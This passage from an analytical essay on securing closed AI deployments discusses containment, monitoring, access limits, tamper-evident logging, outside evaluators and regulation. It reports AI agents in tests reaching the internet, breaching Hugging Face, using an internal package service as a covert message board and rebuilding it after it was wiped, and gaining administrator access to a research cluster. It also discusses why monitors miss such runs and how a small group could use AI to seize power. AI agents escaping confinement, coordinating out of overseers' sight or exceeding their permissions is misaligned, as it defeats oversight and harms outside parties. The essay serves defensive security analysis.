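Irregular told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape". That is fair, because the path to the internet was already open, but nobody had checked that the boundary existed. A simple program could try to contact an outside address before each test and cancel the test if the connection succeeded. This check would probably have caught Irregular's fault, but it would not have caught OpenAI's, because OpenAI's environment blocked direct access and the models found unknown flaws in the software around it.

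OpenAI's design also broke two of Lampson's rules. The models were allowed to contact an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. The transitivity rule required this service to be either trustworthy or confined as tightly as the models. The service also stored what the models wrote, which gave them a memory that outlasted each test. Agents that were supposed to work alone used the service as a message board. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service in July, they wiped the board without realising its importance, and the agents had made another by 8 July.

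OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. It says that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. Outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research reviewed the case, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of May's events therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

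The delay matters for any closed deployment that relies on a cap, because a slow leak gives the owner time to respond only if somebody is watching for it. At one megabit a second, about 580 gigabytes can leave in 54 days, which is more than half of the terabyte of weights.

Monitoring is hard when the model's task is to attack systems. Irregular says that existing monitors flag most of a test's legitimate activity as suspicious, and that its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. A reviewer who read the records of a random 1% of those runs, about 1,400, would have had only a 6% chance of seeing even one of the six. A monitor that caught 99% of real cases and raised false alarms on 0.1% of the others would have flagged about 147 runs, nearly all of them harmless, but staff could read those records in a few days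 and would probably find all six.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company tested its monitors on an incident it had already studied in detail, which is an easier test than a new kind of misbehaviour.

Test designers can also reduce models' incentive to look for a way out. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. Some of the 198 may have been impossible. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding models for reporting them, might lead fewer models to try to cross the boundary, though it would not strengthen it.

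### Testing behind an air gap

An air gap would have stopped all these models from reaching outside companies' systems, whether through a wrong setting or an unknown software flaw. It is especially justified when developers switch off other safeguards to measure a model's full abilities. Anthropic accepts that such tests are safe only with adequate containment.

The main objection is that tests without internet access are less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. Without it, a test might underestimate how dangerous a model is, and the developer might then release it. This is a good reason to connect some tests, but it does not justify the connection in Anthropic's tests, where the instructions told the models that there was no internet access.

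The other objection to an air gap is the work and delay it adds. Staff have to copy software packages across the gap, keep them up to date and provide separate machines, while Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results. OpenAI's new controls fall short of a full air gap, yet the company reports that they required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a race to reject containment that slowed them down too much. They also warned that an air gap does not protect monitoring systems or test results from a model on the same side. An air-gapped network therefore needs internal boundaries too, since OpenAI's models gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters.

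A reasonable compromise is to test highly capable models with reduced safeguards behind an air gap, and to simulate the parts of the internet the tests need. Developers could reserve live connections for tests that cannot work without them, and have someone ready to stop the run. The choice is easier for the owner of a closed deployment, because if the model will run without internet access, an offline test with the same tools, files and permissions is also more realistic.

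## How few people should have access

Joint approval and limits on outgoing data make each person with access less dangerous, but an owner still has to decide how many people to let in. Security specialists, including most of those RAND consulted, want fewer people to have access. People who worry about what an organisation's own leaders might do want more people to have access, or at least to be able to see what the leaders are doing.

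### What a small group gains

Each extra person with access could turn malicious or lose a password. By the insider formula, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of people, as long as that risk is small. But in a smaller group, each person may take on more jobs. An administrator who runs the machines, keeps the logs and approves his own changes is more dangerous than three who each do one of those jobs, so cutting staff can undo separation of duties.

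A small group is also better at keeping secrets. This matters most for short secrets, which an egress cap cannot protect. But it is just as good at hiding things that ought to come out, such as a failed safety test.

Limiting access to a few people should also make responsibility clearer. If only two people can edit the system prompt, an investigator has only two people to question. However, an organisation with 200 people can get most of this benefit through separate accounts and good logs, while two people who share a password don't get it at all.

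### What a small group can hide

The most serious argument against restricting access to a small group is that the group could use the AI systems to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to help or might expose a plot. AI systems that could do all this work would remove that obstacle. If only a few executives or officials could use the most capable systems, they would have help with strategy, hacking and weapons design that nobody else could match. A chief executive could also have the AI systems train later systems to be secretly loyal to him.

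Davidson and colleagues expect such leaders to demand exclusive access "on security or productivity grounds". Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether an argument for a small group is sincere security advice or an excuse.

This argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, which the three researchers considered far beyond the systems of April 2025. They make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. A chatbot that helps researchers study plutonium would not let its operators take over a country. But lesser abuses need much less capable AI. For example, a director could have a closed model search employees' conversations for critics, and the isolation that protects the model would also hide the search.

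Davidson and colleagues recommend securing AI systems even against senior executives and sharing AI capabilities with several independent parties. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but not government oversight, at least not alone. Sharing capabilities seems to conflict with the advice to limit access to small groups, but the other parties can use a model without holding its weights, which avoids part of the conflict.

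Mistakes and misuse may also go unreported in a small group. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of doing harm in a year, and each colleague has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting it, all independently.

| People with access | Chance that someone does harm | Chance of harm that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.03% |

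With 50 people, unreported harm is rare, but harm of any kind is about 49 times as likely as with one person. If the harm is theft of the weights, a report comes too late, so the chance of any harm (middle column) matters most and the group should be small. If the harm is misuse that could go on for months, the chance of unreported harm (last column) matters more.

The 10% is probably too generous. People who use the same chatbot don't normally see one another's conversations, so even fifty users provide very little oversight. To catch misuse, an owner needs people who can read the logs. Someone also needs to act on what those people find, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach showed.

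The last argument for more people is that a service can fail when key staff leave. If each administrator has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, a service with one administrator has a 15% chance of losing everyone who can run it. If administrators decide independently, the chance falls to about 2% with two and about 0.3% with three. Having three administrators removes most of this risk, so it is a poor reason to have thirty.

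### Apollo's tiers and oversight board

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an early proposal for dividing access in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper discusses internal deployment, the use of an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. The users could be the whole company, selected teams, a few leaders or only other AI systems. According to the paper, limiting access to selected teams reduces the risk from unchecked access but may make it harder to hold people to account for how they use the system. Limiting it to a few leaders leaves almost no meaningful oversight.

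Their proposal would give full access to selected staff with security clearances, such as security researchers, and limited access or none to others, such as the sales team. Permissions would narrow as the models became more capable. An internal team would test each model and set up the technical limits. An independent board would then decide who, if anyone, could use the model and for what. The board could review usage daily, audit permissions and ask outside experts for help.

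Having a separate board oversee a small group of users answers much of the objection that small groups can hide misuse, but it relies heavily on the board's independence. Stix and colleagues suggest appointing outside experts or, for the most capable systems, government officials. They concede that an external board may still fail, depending on who can disband or overrule it. A board would offer little protection against a chief executive who can dismiss it.

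### A separate number for each kind of access

An owner can also set a different number for each of the four kinds of access. The table shows how the invented company might do this.

| Kind of access | People | Reason for the number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | 3, of whom two must agree | A theft is permanent | Two of them could collude |
| Changing the model, system prompt or tools | 4, with a second approval | One edit can affect every user | They may control what the logs record |
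| Using the model | 60 | They need it for their work | They can carry answers out |
| Seeing the logs | 3, with a different manager from the rest | Somebody has to notice misuse | The logs contain users' secrets |

This seems better than a single limit for everyone because it is strict where harm is permanent and allows more people where they are useful. But the numbers are correct only if a search of the reach graph confirms them. At the invented company, the first row would be false until the platform administrators, backup administrators and technicians could no longer copy the weights while acting alone.

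Using the system can also involve changing it. If the model has a tool for running code or editing files, a user who asks it to use that tool is changing the system through the model. The owner then has to either remove the tool or count that user among the people who can change the system.

Access to the logs is itself sensitive, since a spy might prefer a complete log of Venado's conversations to the weights. One solution is to let auditors see who used the system, when, and which files it opened, but require a second approval before they read the conversations. Auditors may then miss misuse that is visible only in the text.

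### Logs that show when someone has changed them

Administrators who control the machine that stores a log can usually edit the log. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash, a short number computed from data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.

1. The system writes the first log entry and computes its hash.
2. For each later entry, it computes a hash of the new entry together with the previous hash. The latest hash therefore depends on every entry so far.
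3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to the auditors, who keep it on a machine that the administrators do not control.
4. To check the log, the auditors recompute all the hashes from the entries and compare the results with the ones they kept.

If an administrator alters entry 500 of 1,000, every hash from the 500th onward changes. He can recompute them on his own machine, but he can't change the copies that the auditors already have. He can still alter, undetected, any entries written since the auditors last received a hash. At 1,000 entries a day, that is up to about 42 entries if the system sends a hash every hour, and usually one or none if it sends one every minute.

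The method suits sealed systems because a hash is typically only 32 bytes, so a very slow one-way link could carry out a day of hourly hashes (768 bytes). Someone who controlled the link could send a stolen encryption key in place of a hash, but the auditors would discover this when the value didn't match the log.

A Merkle tree reduces how much of the log an auditor has to read. The system hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. About 20 hashes are then enough to prove that a particular entry belongs to a log of a million entries, so an auditor can check one suspicious entry without seeing anyone else's conversation.

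Tamper-evident logging reveals a deletion but does not restore what was deleted, so auditors also need a copy of the log. More importantly, it protects only what the system recorded. An operator who controls the serving software can stop it from writing an entry, or have it write a false one, and the hashes will still match. This is harder if separate parts of the system keep their own logs. If the storage log shows that someone opened the weights file and the serving log shows nothing, one of them is wrong. The logs should also have different administrators so that no one person can falsify both.

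### What outside evaluators need to see

Outside evaluators are useful because their jobs don't depend on the people they check. But they may need deep access, which increases the number of people who have it. Stix and colleagues would let evaluators read a model's written reasoning and retrain the model during tests. They suggest that evaluators could work on site, in a secure environment that they can't take information out of.

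An evaluator who retrains the model is changing it, so they no longer fit in the last row of the table. The owner can provide a separate copy for these tests so that mistakes don't affect users. That copy needs the same protection as the original.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

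Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members, with company computers, office space and access to internal tools. The team can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. It presumably can't copy a model's weights either, because they would reveal much of the architecture.

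Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR as the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but the comparison is too favorable because banks do not choose their examiners.

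In an earlier review, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would have helped competitors go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that the review was separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge, so it is not a test of the new arrangement.

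Even so, METR was able to disagree with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Readers who can't see the evidence have to decide whom to trust, but they are still better off than if they had heard only from Anthropic.

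Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies complicate that decision. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, however, was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose financially than METR if it offends Anthropic.

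OpenAI was further behind in October, when it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It doesn't seem to have publicly announced those contracts since. It had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, including Mikita Balesni, a co-author of Apollo's primer, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute shows why staff need written rules on what they may tell an evaluator. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, except for the excluded categories.

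Attackers can also get in through evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that they later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A company that gives evaluators access should include them in its reach graph, along with anyone who administers their computers.

### What regulators can ask for

Regulators are another possible check on a small group, since they can receive information that a company would not publish. Delaney and colleagues propose risk reports in which developers argue that an internal model is acceptably safe by considering the means, motive and opportunity of both the model and the staff. A developer would report at least every three months, and would update the report within 14 days if something invalidated the argument.

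Most of the evidence about staff would go into a confidential annex. Besides the headcounts described earlier, it would cover background checks, breaches of security rules, the number of people flagged as possible risks, who may have which access, how the company monitors them, and the results of security tests that assume a hostile insider. The headcounts could be public, because a statement that "fewer than 20 people can copy the weights" would help a thief very little and would let the public hold the company to that limit.

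Current rules ask for less than this.

| Rules | In force | Internal use | Security and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and report on these risks to the state | They describe how they protect unreleased weights and use outside assessors, but need no audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Substantially the same | Substantially the same |
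| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Legal duties behind it since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Signatories describe how their models are used, including to develop other models | They describe their security measures, guard against insiders and, with exceptions, have outsiders evaluate their models |

None of the provisions that Delaney and colleagues cite limits the number of people with access or requires a company to disclose it. California and New York require a developer to describe its safeguards and follow its own plan, but they set no minimum standard, so the plan can be undemanding. The EU code binds only companies that sign it, although others have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. It is also less clear that the Act covers models used only inside a company.

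A legal limit on the number of people with access would have a precedent. Stix and colleagues point to US rules on new chemicals, where the restrictions on test marketing include a cap on how many people may have access to the substance. An AI regulator could ask for a similar cap for each kind of access without choosing the number itself.

Even this would change little for many closed deployments. The laws in the table apply mainly to companies that develop models, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An organisation that runs a model from an outside supplier would usually have to set the limits in its own policy or in the supply contract.
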